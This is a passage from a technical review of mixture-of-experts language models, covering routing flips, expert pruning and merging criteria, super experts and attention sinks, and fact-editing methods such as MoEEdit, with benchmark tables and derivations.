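A small average effect can hide larger ones that cancel. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* examined the route flips that occur when a model reads its attention cache at 4 bits, and separated those that raised the loss from those that lowered it. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful flips added 0.204 to the average loss and helpful ones removed 0.182. A route's effect on the loss also depended on the rest of the computation. In OLMoE, the routes of the quantized run raised the loss by 0.009 when imposed on an otherwise undisturbed run, but by 0.018 in the quantized run itself. An estimate made by changing only the route may therefore be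 too low for an edit that also changes what the experts receive.

### Do routers and experts adapt to each other?

A router and its experts train together, so a route that suits one set of experts may not suit another. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* by comparing models trained with a fixed or varying k, the number of experts used for each token at each layer. The usual method fixes k at 8, so the expert ranked eighth always runs and the one ranked ninth never does. The elastic method draws k at random from 6 to 10 for each token at each layer, with values near 8 the most likely, so the eighth expert runs 65% of the time and the ninth 35%. The average k is still 8, and both models use exactly eight experts after training.

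Fine-tuning with a variable k raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 30.57 to 31.41 in OLMoE and from 56.42 to 58.44 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of Qwen3's gain came from a 14-point rise on one benchmark, and the other eight improved by about 0.5 points on average. Fine-tuning this way also made each training step 3% to 5% slower.

The two OLMoE models chose a different top-ranked expert for 13.6% of tokens, but on average only 0.57 of the eight selected experts differed (7.1%). Training with a variable k thus changed how the experts were ranked more than which ones ran. Chai and colleagues then swapped the two models' routers and left all other weights unchanged.

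| Router | Score with other weights from fixed-k training | Score with other weights from variable-k training |
|---|---|---|
| From fixed-k training | 30.57 | 31.29 |
| From variable-k training | 30.86 | 31.41 |

Chai and colleagues conclude that the full gain requires a router and experts that have adapted to each other, since neither swap reaches 31.41, but the support for this is limited. If each router worked best with its own experts, both swaps should have lowered the score, but the fixed-k experts did better with the new router than with their own. Most of the gain (0.72 of 0.84 points) came from weights outside the router. Differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points are also small for benchmark averages.

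Training experts under an unusual router tests more clearly whether they can adapt. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained models of about 80 million parameters and found that five variants of one routing method reached perplexities within one point of each other. Fixed rules that assign tokens by a hash function or at random raised perplexity by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, in single runs. *Self-Routing* (2026), at GPT-2 scale, reports that a router with no parameters of its own stayed competitive with a learned one, while random routing did substantially worse. Experts can evidently adapt to many routing schemes during training, but they can no longer adapt when an edit reroutes tokens after training.

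### Removing the jump

Researchers can test whether the jump itself does harm by using routers without one. Tran Huu and colleagues keep top-k routing but also run any unselected expert whose score is within ε of the lowest selected score. The extra expert's gate weight is near zero when the gap between the two scores is close to ε, and grows as the gap shrinks. When the scores tie, the two experts have equal weights, so the output stays continuous as they change places. Training adjusts ε until, on average, one extra expert runs for every two tokens.

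ReMoE instead avoids the jump by applying ReLU to each router score and using the result as the gate weight, so an expert's weight rises from zero as it becomes active. The number of active experts then varies, and a penalty during training keeps it low. Tran Huu and colleagues note that ReMoE requires a new router and an initial phase that takes nearly as much compute as training a dense model. They compared the methods by perplexity, where lower is better, on a small language model with 16 experts and k = 2, using ordinary text and an adversarially altered version of it.

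| Router | Experts per token after training | Perplexity, ordinary text | Perplexity, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 2 | 35.52 | 44.18 |
| ReMoE | varies | 35.35 | 44.00 |
| Smoothed during training only | 2 | 34.62 | 43.18 |
| Smoothed throughout | 2.5 | 34.35 | 42.85 |

About three quarters of the benefit of smoothing remained after the trained model was switched back to the ordinary top-2 router, which has jumps. Smoothing therefore helped mainly by improving training. The version that kept smoothing after training also runs 25% more experts, which may explain some of the remaining benefit. With every router, perplexity was 24% to 25% higher on the altered text than on ordinary text, whereas smoothing should have helped most on the altered text if jumps made the model fragile. In a vision-language model with 5.6 billion parameters, smoothing raised the average benchmark score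 from 54.53 to 55.07, and restoring ordinary routing lowered it only to 54.98.

*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes routing random during training but keeps the jump afterward. During training, the router samples a set of k experts with probability proportional to the exponential of the set's total score. Each expert's chance of selection has an exact derivative, so training can adjust which experts the router selects as well as their gate weights. After training, the model uses the most probable set, which is the k experts with the highest scores.

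Compared with conventional fine-tuning, this raised OLMoE's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45.9 to 50.2, but slightly lowered its programming score, from 23.2 to 22.8. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it left the GSM8K score unchanged at 53.3 and raised the translation score from 30.0 to 39.2. Replacing that model's trained router with ReMoE gave scores well below those from conventional fine-tuning, according to the comparison Zhao and colleagues cite: 46.3 on GSM8K and 17.0 on translation.

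Variable k, smoothing and random selection all let experts near the boundary run during training, and all improved average results even with hard top-k selection afterwards. These results fit Yoon and colleagues' view that a lack of feedback about unselected experts makes routers worse, and they give little reason to think the jump harms average performance. None of these experiments measured how predictable edits are.

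### When a flip changes the answer

These results may mean that most flips are harmless because they swap experts with low gate weights or similar outputs. The short routing terms and the low flip rates from single-layer swaps support this reading, although neither experiment measured how similar the swapped experts were. Alternatively, flips may have real effects that don't show up in averages, as the fragile tokens and the cancelling losses suggest.

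Both can be true if a change of route, like a rounding error, shifts the log-odds by a similar amount everywhere but changes the answer only where no answer is clearly most likely. The Qwen3 figures are consistent with this: converted to log-odds, the gaps between the router's choice and the best route are about 0.7 for confident tokens and 0.8 for ambiguous and fragile ones. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded average probabilities, but it suggests that confident tokens are insensitive largely because one answer is already much more likely than the rest, not because their experts are interchangeable.

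Changing the route is also more likely to alter a longer output. If each token has an independent 3% chance of changing, only about 5% of 100-token answers would keep every token, although many of the changed answers might mean the same thing.

*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* found that the routing margin doesn't show which flips do harm. The model's confidence in its next token is probably a better guide to where a flip could change the output, but it doesn't show whether the change would be an improvement.

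## Evidence from removing experts

Removing an expert takes away every route that used it, whereas experiments with forced routes leave every expert in the model. Engineers remove experts to save memory, since even idle experts have to stay loaded. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, the experts hold 116 of the 122 billion parameters. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* that deleting half the experts would free 115 GB.

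Anyone removing experts must decide which ones to remove and what the layer will compute for the tokens that would have used them. Most published work concerns the first decision. Researchers often leave the second implicit, so "pruning" covers edits with very different effects.

### Three ways to remove an expert

In the four-expert layer from earlier, experts A, B, C and D have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and k = 2. So A and B run, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A researcher can remove B in three ways.

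- Zeroing sets B's output to zero and changes nothing else. A keeps its weight of 0.73.
- Zeroing and rescaling also raises the remaining weights until they sum to one, so A's weight becomes 1.
- Deletion takes B out before the router selects. The router promotes C, and the new weights are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for C.

The table shows how far each operation moves the layer's output when every expert's output has length 1. A's output is at right angles to the others in both columns.

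| Operation | Experts that run | Change if B and C are at right angles | Change if B and C have a cosine similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | A | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Zeroing and rescaling | A | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Deletion | A and C | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Zeroing measures what B contributed, while deletion measures the difference between B's contribution and that of its replacement, C. Deletion can therefore make an important expert look dispensable if the replacement does nearly the same thing, but it can also do more harm than zeroing if the replacement does something else. In this example, deletion changes the output less than zeroing only if the cosine similarity of B and C is above 0.47.

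All three operations change the input to later layers, so the routers there may select different experts. *TENP* (2026) counted how often each surviving expert in a DeepSeek model ran before and after pruning. Some ran less often afterward, and some stopped running entirely. If a router's input stays the same, removing one expert can't lower another's rank, so the inputs to these routers must have changed because of pruning in earlier layers. Selection changed more in deep layers.

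### The error from deletion

Lasby and colleagues derive the error from deletion for routers whose gate weights sum to one. Suppose that a token would have used expert j, and that the router promotes expert i in its place with the new weight g_i′. Deletion doesn't change the ratios between the surviving experts' weights. Their total goes from 1 − g_j to 1 − g_i′, so each of them grows by a factor of (1 − g_i′)/(1 − g_j). Subtracting the new output from the old one gives

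(g_j E_j − g_i′ E_i) − [(g_j − g_i′)/(1 − g_j)] Σ g_n E_n

where the sum runs over the surviving experts that the token already used. (Lasby and colleagues write the second denominator slightly differently. The version here follows when g_i′ is the promoted expert's final weight.)

The first bracket is the substitution error, and the rest is the renormalisation error. When i and j nearly tie, the substitution error is the same jump that a route flip causes. In the example, the substitution error is 0.27 times B's output minus 0.25 times C's, while the renormalisation error is only 0.02 times A's output.

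The promoted expert never has a larger weight than the deleted one, so the length of the substitution error is at most g_j(‖E_j‖ + ‖E_i‖). An engineer can't easily minimise this directly, because the promoted expert varies from token to token. Lasby and colleagues therefore score each expert by the part they can measure in advance,

S_j = average of g_j‖E_j‖ over the tokens that select j

and delete the experts with the lowest scores. They call this method REAP, for Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning. An older criterion, frequency, deletes the experts that the router selects least often. Because REAP averages only over the tokens that use an expert, it can keep a specialist that rarely runs but contributes a lot when it does.

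The score measures size and ignores direction, which limits how well it can predict the effect of removing a single expert. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the lengths of the experts' outputs don't generally determine which removal changes a layer least, even when all gate weights are equal. Suppose three experts with equal weights output the numbers 8, 3 and 10, and a researcher zeroes one expert and rescales the weights of the other two. Removing the first, second or third expert moves the average by 0.5, 2 or 1.5 respectively, so removing the first does the least harm. If the third output is −10 instead, the average moves by 3.8, 1.3 or 5.2, and removing the second does the least harm, although every output has the same length as before.

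Removing several experts adds interactions between them. Tseng and colleagues bound the squared substitution error by a multiple of

(Σ g_j‖E_j‖)²

where the sum covers the deleted experts that a token would have used. If two such experts each contribute 0.1, their separate squares add up to 0.02, but the square of their sum is 0.04. In GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, the average interaction between two experts was a third as large as the average term for one expert.

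HOPE chooses the set of experts that minimises the whole expression. REAP is close to the special case that leaves out interactions between experts. When each method removed a large share of the experts, HOPE did better than REAP in every test on software engineering tasks, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Scores for individual experts therefore leave out part of the damage, and that part grows with the number of experts removed.

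### The error from merging

Engineers can also merge similar experts by averaging their weights. The router still scores the original experts, and the merged expert receives the sum of their gate weights. Lasby and colleagues analyse this by writing the contribution of two experts as

g_i E_i + g_j E_j = (g_i + g_j)[r E_i + (1 − r)E_j]

where r = g_i/(g_i + g_j) is the share of the pair's weight that goes to expert i. The router chooses a new r for every token, but a merged expert has one fixed mixture α. If the merged expert's output is a fixed mixture of the original outputs, which is only roughly true of averaged weights, the squared error for a token is

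(g_i + g_j)²(r − α)²‖E_i − E_j‖²

The best α is the average of r. If the three factors are roughly independent, the remaining average error is proportional to the variance of r. Merging therefore causes the most error when the two experts compute different things and the router varies the balance between them.

Suppose a pair of experts has a total weight of 0.4 and outputs of length 1 at right angles, and r is 0.9 for half the tokens and 0.1 for the rest. The best merged expert has an error of 0.23 on every token. Zeroing expert j gives an error of 0.04 on half the tokens and 0.36 on the others, so its mean squared error is slightly higher. Merging is therefore not always worse under the formula, as Lasby and colleagues acknowledge.

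Pruning an expert also causes an error that no choice of gate weight can remove. In *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression*, Cao, Shao and colleagues (2026) consider the best case, in which a surviving expert replaces the deleted one with an ideal weight for each token. The remaining error is g_j‖E_j‖, the size of the deleted expert's contribution, times the sine of the angle between the two experts' outputs. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.9, the error is 44% of the size of that contribution.

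Cao and colleagues found that both kinds of error grow by three to four orders of magnitude from the first layers to the last in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. With a quarter of the expert parameters removed, merging disturbed the layer outputs more than REAP did in Qwen3, which has many small experts, but less than REAP did in Mixtral, which has eight large ones.

### Results for REAP, frequency and merging

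Lasby and colleagues removed 25% or 50% of the experts in each layer, without retraining, and tested the models on two sets of coding benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Unpruned | Frequency, 25% removed | REAP, 25% removed | Frequency, 50% removed | REAP, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.551 | 0.452 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.308 | 0.515 |
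| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 0.010 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 0.631 | 0.284 | 0.640 | 0.056 | 0.624 |

The criterion for choosing which experts to remove makes almost no difference when a quarter of them are removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it determines whether Qwen3-Coder-480B can write code at all when half are removed. Frequency pruning also did badly in Tseng and colleagues' comparison of five criteria, coming last in 43 of 54 conditions.

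Most of REAP's advantage seems to come from measuring the size of the experts' outputs. A simpler criterion, EAN (expert activation norm), adds up ‖E_j‖ over the tokens that select an expert and ignores the gate weight. When EAN was used to remove half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model scored 0.580 on the same coding average. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, it scored 0.536 with EAN, 0.522 with REAP and zero with the frequency criterion.

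Merging did badly on long outputs. When the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B was halved, two merging methods scored 0.364 and 0.397 on code, while REAP scored 0.541. But on multiple-choice questions, one of the merging methods, HC-SMoE, scored 0.542 and REAP only 0.503. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When Lasby and colleagues had the compressed models generate text, the merged models' predictions moved away from the original's faster than the REAP model's did as the text grew longer. A model can therefore fail at generating long outputs and still pass a multiple-choice test. The frequency-pruned version of Qwen3-Coder-480B that scored 0.010 on code still scored 0.506 on multiple choice, down from 0.750.

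The scores also depend on the text used to compute them. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. This may be because an expert that is unimportant for the calibration text can still be important for other text. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) found that in a 35-billion-parameter model, the 64 experts that each layer used most for code and the 64 it used most for encyclopedia text overlapped by only 16%, compared with 25% for random sets.

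### The same experts, removed in different ways

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, removed the same experts each time and varied only the operation. They ranked experts by activation size, disabled the lower half in every layer and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They tested the three operations above and a form of deletion in which the gate weights of the experts that run, including the promoted one, are their original probabilities from the softmax over all experts.

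| Model | Intact | Zeroing | Zeroing and rescaling | Deletion | Deletion with original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 113 | 74 | 44 | 10,302 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, zeroing with and without rescaling leaves the same experts running, but the resulting perplexities differ by a factor of 15,000. The cause is the scale of the expert outputs relative to the residual stream. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with gate weights that sum to less than one. In OLMoE's version of the four-expert example, A and B have weights of 0.57 and 0.21. Zeroing B and rescaling raises A's weight by 75%, to 1, and later layers receive a much larger signal than any in training. Qwen3 and Granite (a family of small models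 from IBM) were trained with weights that sum to one, so the damaging operation for them is zeroing without rescaling, which lets the sum fall below one. Cheng and colleagues' rule, that the operation furthest from the training convention does the most harm, correctly predicted the most harmful operation for all five instruction-tuned models they tested.

Ordinary deletion can also change the scale. In a model like OLMoE, masking the deleted experts before the softmax divides every remaining probability by 1 − p, where p is the deleted experts' total probability. If p is one half, the remaining experts' weights double. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) compared this rescaling with keeping the original probabilities and found that rescaling lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Granite and Moonlight, whose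 weights sum to one in training, rescaling raised accuracy by 2.1 and 1.7 points relative to keeping the original probabilities when half the experts were removed. The perplexities in the table mostly agree with these results, but OLMoE's was lower with ordinary deletion (233 against 352). Ali and colleagues used a different version of OLMoE and a different set of experts.

These results qualify the view that the renormalisation error is small. It usually is when the gate weights sum to one, as Lasby and colleagues assume. When they don't, renormalising after removing an expert also rescales the whole layer, which can have a larger effect than the removal. A researcher who ablates an expert in OLMoE and then normalises the remaining weights makes this mistake.

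Ali and colleagues also tested what to put in place of a deleted expert. The table gives OLMoE's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tasks with half the experts removed. The intact model scores 66.8.

| What fills the deleted expert's place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The router's next choice, with its original probability | 51.5 |
| The deleted expert's average output, a fixed vector | 49.1 |
| The surviving expert with the most similar weights | 45.4 |

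A fixed vector is a better replacement for a deleted expert than the most similar surviving expert, and the same was true in the other three models they tested. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, they also looked for surviving experts whose output, after simple scaling and shifting, could predict a deleted expert's output. At most 3 of 832 deleted experts had one that met a modest threshold. Experts in these models are therefore rarely duplicates, so deleting one replaces its computation with a different one. The router's next choice does better than a fixed replacement, probably because the router picks it separately for each token.

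### Super experts

A few experts matter so much that removing them disables the model. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found them while tracing the source of massive activations, a handful of numbers in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others. They define a super expert as one whose largest output value is in the top 0.5% of all experts, exceeds a tenth of the largest value in the model, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form. They found the same super experts whatever text they used, both before and after instruction training.

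To test how important these experts are, Su, Li and colleagues skipped them whenever the router selected them, which is closest to zeroing. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Model | Super experts | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
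|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

The last two rows come from harder tests in which the model writes out long chains of reasoning. On mathematics problems, the models without super experts repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit. The random controls hardly changed any score, so neither the number of experts removed nor the layer they came from explains the damage.

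The damage appears to come from the loss of attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation, which is that the softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one even when no token is relevant, and the sink receives the excess weight.

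In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the three super experts, in layers 1, 2 and 3, exceptionally high scores for the first token. Each expert adds to the extreme values, called massive activations, in that token's residual stream. The stream carries these values forward, and attention heads in later layers then concentrate on the first token. When Su, Li and colleagues removed all three experts, the massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers.

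An edit that mainly affects one token in three early layers can therefore change how every later token gathers information. Measuring only at the edited token would miss most of this effect.

### A causal audit of single removals

Pruning criteria use averages over many texts to predict the effect of removing an expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this kind of prediction at individual tokens in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They examined four statistics for each expert: how often it runs, the size of its output, how much that size varies, and its average gate weight when it runs.

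At each of 200 token positions, the researchers ranked the active experts by one of these statistics. They zeroed the highest-ranked expert and recorded the change in the next-token loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic identifies important experts, zeroing the highest-ranked one should usually produce the larger change. They repeated this for each combination of four statistics, five layers and three models, which gave 60 comparisons.

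None of the 60 met their standard for a reliable effect, which required two statistical tests to agree after correction for the number of comparisons. The average difference was always less than 0.23 of its standard deviation. As a control, they ranked the experts by the gate weight each received at that token. This ranking predicted the effect of zeroing an expert in OLMoE's last layer, at 0.231 standard deviations, but nowhere else.

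Engmann and colleagues then zeroed several experts at once in OLMoE, choosing them in order from the highest gate weight down. The table gives the average increase in loss in nats (natural-log units).

| Active experts zeroed, out of 8 | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
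| 7 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight active experts from one of the first ten layers raises the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%. The same removal in layer 15, the last, raises the loss by 0.431 nats, which lowers that probability by 35%. Even in layer 15, the median increase is below 0.02 nats, but the worst-affected 5% of tokens see an increase of at least 2.6 nats, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by about 14. Removing experts, like changing routes, does most of its damage on a minority of tokens.

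Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because the early layers are so redundant that most criteria are interchangeable, not because the criteria find dispensable experts. They don't claim that the true effects are zero, and there may be a weak signal in their results. Of the 60 differences, 44 are positive, whereas about 30 would be if the statistics carried no information. For the size of an expert's output, which EAN is based on and REAP includes, 14 of 15 are positive, with an average of about 0.065 standard deviations. An effect that small couldn't be detected in a single comparison of 200 tokens, where the standard error is about 0.07. The comparisons aren't fully independent, so these counts are only suggestive.

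### When the choice of experts matters

Frequency pruning destroyed Qwen3-Coder-480B's ability to write code while REAP preserved it, which suggests that criteria for choosing experts are not interchangeable. But the audit and the pruning experiments involve very different edits.

The audit changes one layer for one token at a time, whereas pruning changes every layer for every token, so small losses can build up. Cheng and colleagues ran an instruction-tuned OLMoE with only the top two experts per token, instead of eight, in all 16 layers. Perplexity rose from 10.9 to 55.7. This is a loss increase of 1.63 nats per token, about 20 times the largest increase from zeroing seven experts in one of the earlier layers. Likewise, a criterion that is only slightly better than chance at any one token may still pick a much better set of experts when the deletion affects millions of tokens.

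The share of experts removed matters because small deletions leave most of the router's preferred experts in place. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing 25% works acceptably with many different choices of experts. At 50%, a token is more likely to lose several of its experts, and the router must replace them with lower-ranked ones. The threshold is not the same for all models, however, since frequency pruning cut Kimi-K2's coding score by more than half at 25%.

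Models also differ in how much it matters which experts are removed. When Cheng and colleagues deleted random halves of the experts in OLMoE, perplexity rose to between 86 and 106, whereas removing the experts with the smallest activations raised it to 233. In Granite-3.1-3B, removing the experts with the smallest activations gave a perplexity of 44, while removing random halves gave 284 to 1,312. Removing random quarters gave between 18 and 19 in all three OLMoE trials, but 21, 25 and 746 in Granite, perhaps because the third set included something essential. The audit's evidence for redundancy comes only from OLMoE, which may be unusually tolerant of a poor choice of experts to remove.

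Super experts may be part of the reason. DeepSeek-V2-Lite collapsed when frequency pruning removed half its experts. When Ali and colleagues spared one super expert, deleting 831 experts instead of 832, accuracy was 60.6, close to the 61.2 achieved with a stronger pruning criterion. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) also describes two versions of a Qwen model that collapsed when frequency pruning removed half their experts, including super experts.

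A frequency count can easily miss such an expert, since it may matter most on just one token per text. Its enormous outputs raise its score under REAP or EAN. Nobody has shown that this happened in Qwen3-Coder-480B. Missing such experts also can't be the only weakness of frequency pruning, which scored 4 to 8 points below the same stronger criterion in OLMoE.

The audit by Engmann and colleagues was unlikely to detect the super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because those experts are in layers 3 and 4 and the audit covered layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. They also measured the loss only at the token where they zeroed an expert, but a super expert also affects other tokens through attention. An early layer can therefore be highly redundant for most tokens and still contain one or two essential experts.

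The audit also used a different operation from REAP and frequency pruning. It zeroed experts and left the other experts and their weights unchanged, while the two pruning methods delete experts and promote replacements, which can repair the damage or add to it. Removing the same half of the experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave a perplexity of 17 under zeroing and 45 under deletion. In OLMoE, zeroing did more harm, with a perplexity of 799 compared with 233 under deletion. The harm from zeroing experts therefore does not reliably predict the harm from deleting them.

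Finally, the audit measured the loss on the next token, but the largest failures of pruning appear in long outputs. Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in their models with fixed average outputs. The models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their score on school mathematics problems and at most 17% of their score on code. Removing the ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, but lowered its score on the 2024 AIME competition from 79% to zero.

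## Evidence from editing facts in mixture-of-experts models

Removing an expert deletes everything it computes, whereas a fact edit is meant to change the answer to one question, such as who owns Bing Videos, and leave all other answers the same. Gu and colleagues argue that this is harder in an MoE model because the edit reroutes tokens in later layers, and that stable routes are central to a good edit. Their measurements clearly show that fact edits reroute tokens, but the evidence that this rerouting is what makes edits worse is weaker.

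### Locate-then-edit in dense models

Most methods that edit facts by changing weights follow a scheme called locate-then-edit, which researchers developed for dense models. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) still counts it among the mainstream approaches. The scheme treats an MLP's last matrix W as an associative memory that maps a key k (the neuron activations that W receives) to a value Wk.

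Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, set out the scheme in three steps.

1. Locate a layer. The editor corrupts the model's representation of the subject, restores the original activation at one layer and token, and records how far the probability of the original answer recovers. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name.
2. Find a target value. With all weights frozen, the editor adds a vector to the chosen MLP's output and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer. The adjusted output is the target v*. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for a neutral prompt such as "Bing Videos is a" close to the original ones.
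3. Change the weights. The editor removes the added vector and solves for a matrix Δ that makes (W + Δ)k close to v*.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit in recent models. *Moir* (2026) reports that factual recall is most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo 2. Tracing doesn't show whether the chosen layer is the best one to edit.

The best-known methods differ in the third step. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits one fact. It requires an exact match and chooses the update that disturbs a set of preserved keys least:

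Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C = K₀K₀ᵀ, and the columns of K₀ are the preserved keys. The update moves the output for any other key k′ by (v* − Wk) times (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), so the outputs for facts with similar keys also shift towards the new answer.

MEMIT, from 2023, edits a whole batch of facts and usually spreads the change over several layers. It no longer requires an exact match, and instead balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones:

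Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + C)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes in output needed for those facts. C now includes a penalty on the size of Δ.

AlphaEdit, from 2025, constrains the update to leave the outputs for preserved keys unchanged. It multiplies the update Δ by a projection P that removes every direction the preserved keys occupy, so that ΔPk′ = 0 for each preserved key k′. Suppose the edited key is (1, 0), the preserved key is (0.6, 0.8), and the output for the edited key has to change by r. Without the projection, the smallest update also changes the preserved output by 0.6r. With it, the update acts only along (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the preserved key, so the preserved output stays the same. The update has to be 25% larger because the edited key's component in that direction is only 0.8. If the two keys had a cosine similarity of 0.95,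 the update would have to be 3.2 times as large as without the projection.

All three methods change only the matrix after the gate, so the edited layer's output is exactly linear in Δ. Gates make the effect nonlinear only in later layers.

### What experts add to the problem

In an MoE layer, each expert n has its own final matrix W_n and computes its own key k_n from the shared input u. If the editor changes each W_n by Δ_n, the layer's output for a token changes by

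Σ g_n Δ_n k_n

where the sum covers the experts that run. The edit doesn't alter the router's input at its own layer, so the gate weights g_n stay the same there.

The editor now has to divide the change among experts. The smallest total update gives each expert a share proportional to g_n²‖k_n‖², the square of its gate weight times the square of its key's length. In the four-expert example, where A and B have gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, A would supply 88% of the change if their keys had the same length. A paraphrase that the router sends to B but not to A would then lose most of the edit. Changing experts that the original prompt doesn't use can't help that prompt, but it might help a paraphrase that does use them.

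The experts' updates also depend on one another, because only their weighted sum has to reach the target. One layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, so solving directly for all of the layer's updates together requires inverting a matrix with 98,304 rows and columns.

Finally, the edit changes the input to later routers. If one of them selects a different expert, the resulting jump can cause further flips.

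### How MoEEdit works

MoEEdit is Gu and colleagues' editor for this setting. They begin with the effect of the edit on a later router. If the edit changes that router's input by δu, it changes the scores by Eᵀδu, where the columns of E are the expert vectors e_n. The gate weights then change by approximately

δg ≈ J·Eᵀ·δu

J is the matrix of softmax derivatives, diag(g) − ggᵀ. The change in expert n's weight is g_n(δs_n − Σ g_j δs_j), so an expert gains weight if its score rises by more than the weighted average of the score changes across experts.

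For this analysis, Gu and colleagues apply the softmax to all the experts and leave out top-k selection to make g differentiable everywhere, so the formula can't describe a jump. In the four-expert example, a softmax over all the experts gives C a weight of 0.19. If an edit raises C's score from 0.9 to 1.1, the formula predicts that this weight rises to 0.22. In the top-2 layer, the same edit makes C replace B, so C's gate weight jumps from 0 to 0.29 and B's falls from 0.27 to 0. If the edit raises C's score only to 0.95, the formula predicts a small shift, but the gate weights in the top-2 layer don't change.

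Gu and colleagues' remedy is to keep δu close to zero for text that the edit should not affect. For each expert, they collect the keys it computes on a sample of this preserved text and find the eigenvectors of the keys' covariance matrix. They keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02, along which preserved keys have very small components, and build a projection P_n from them. They then restrict every update to the form Δ_n = Δ̂_nP_n. If P_nk_n is zero for a preserved prompt, the expert's output doesn't change, and neither does any later router's input.

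This argument doesn't need the softmax formula, because a top-k router chooses the same experts as before when δu is exactly zero. For text that the sample doesn't represent well, δu will be small but not zero. The formula then suggests a proportionally small shift in routing, but it leaves out the jump that occurs when a token switches experts, as some tokens with narrow margins will.

To avoid the huge matrix, MoEEdit solves for one expert at a time. It holds the others fixed and subtracts their outputs from the target of each fact i, which leaves a remainder r_i. With k̃_i = P_nk_i for the projected key and g_i for the expert's gate weight on that fact, the best update for the expert is

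Δ̂_n = (Σ g_i r_i k̃_iᵀ)(Σ g_i² k̃_i k̃_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In Qwen3, this requires inverting only a 768-by-768 matrix. The solver makes several passes over the experts, visiting them in random order and skipping those that no fact in the batch uses. The problem is convex, so the passes converge to the joint solution. Gu and colleagues used four passes for layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3 and ten for layer 5 of GPT-OSS-20B.

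### A thousand edits

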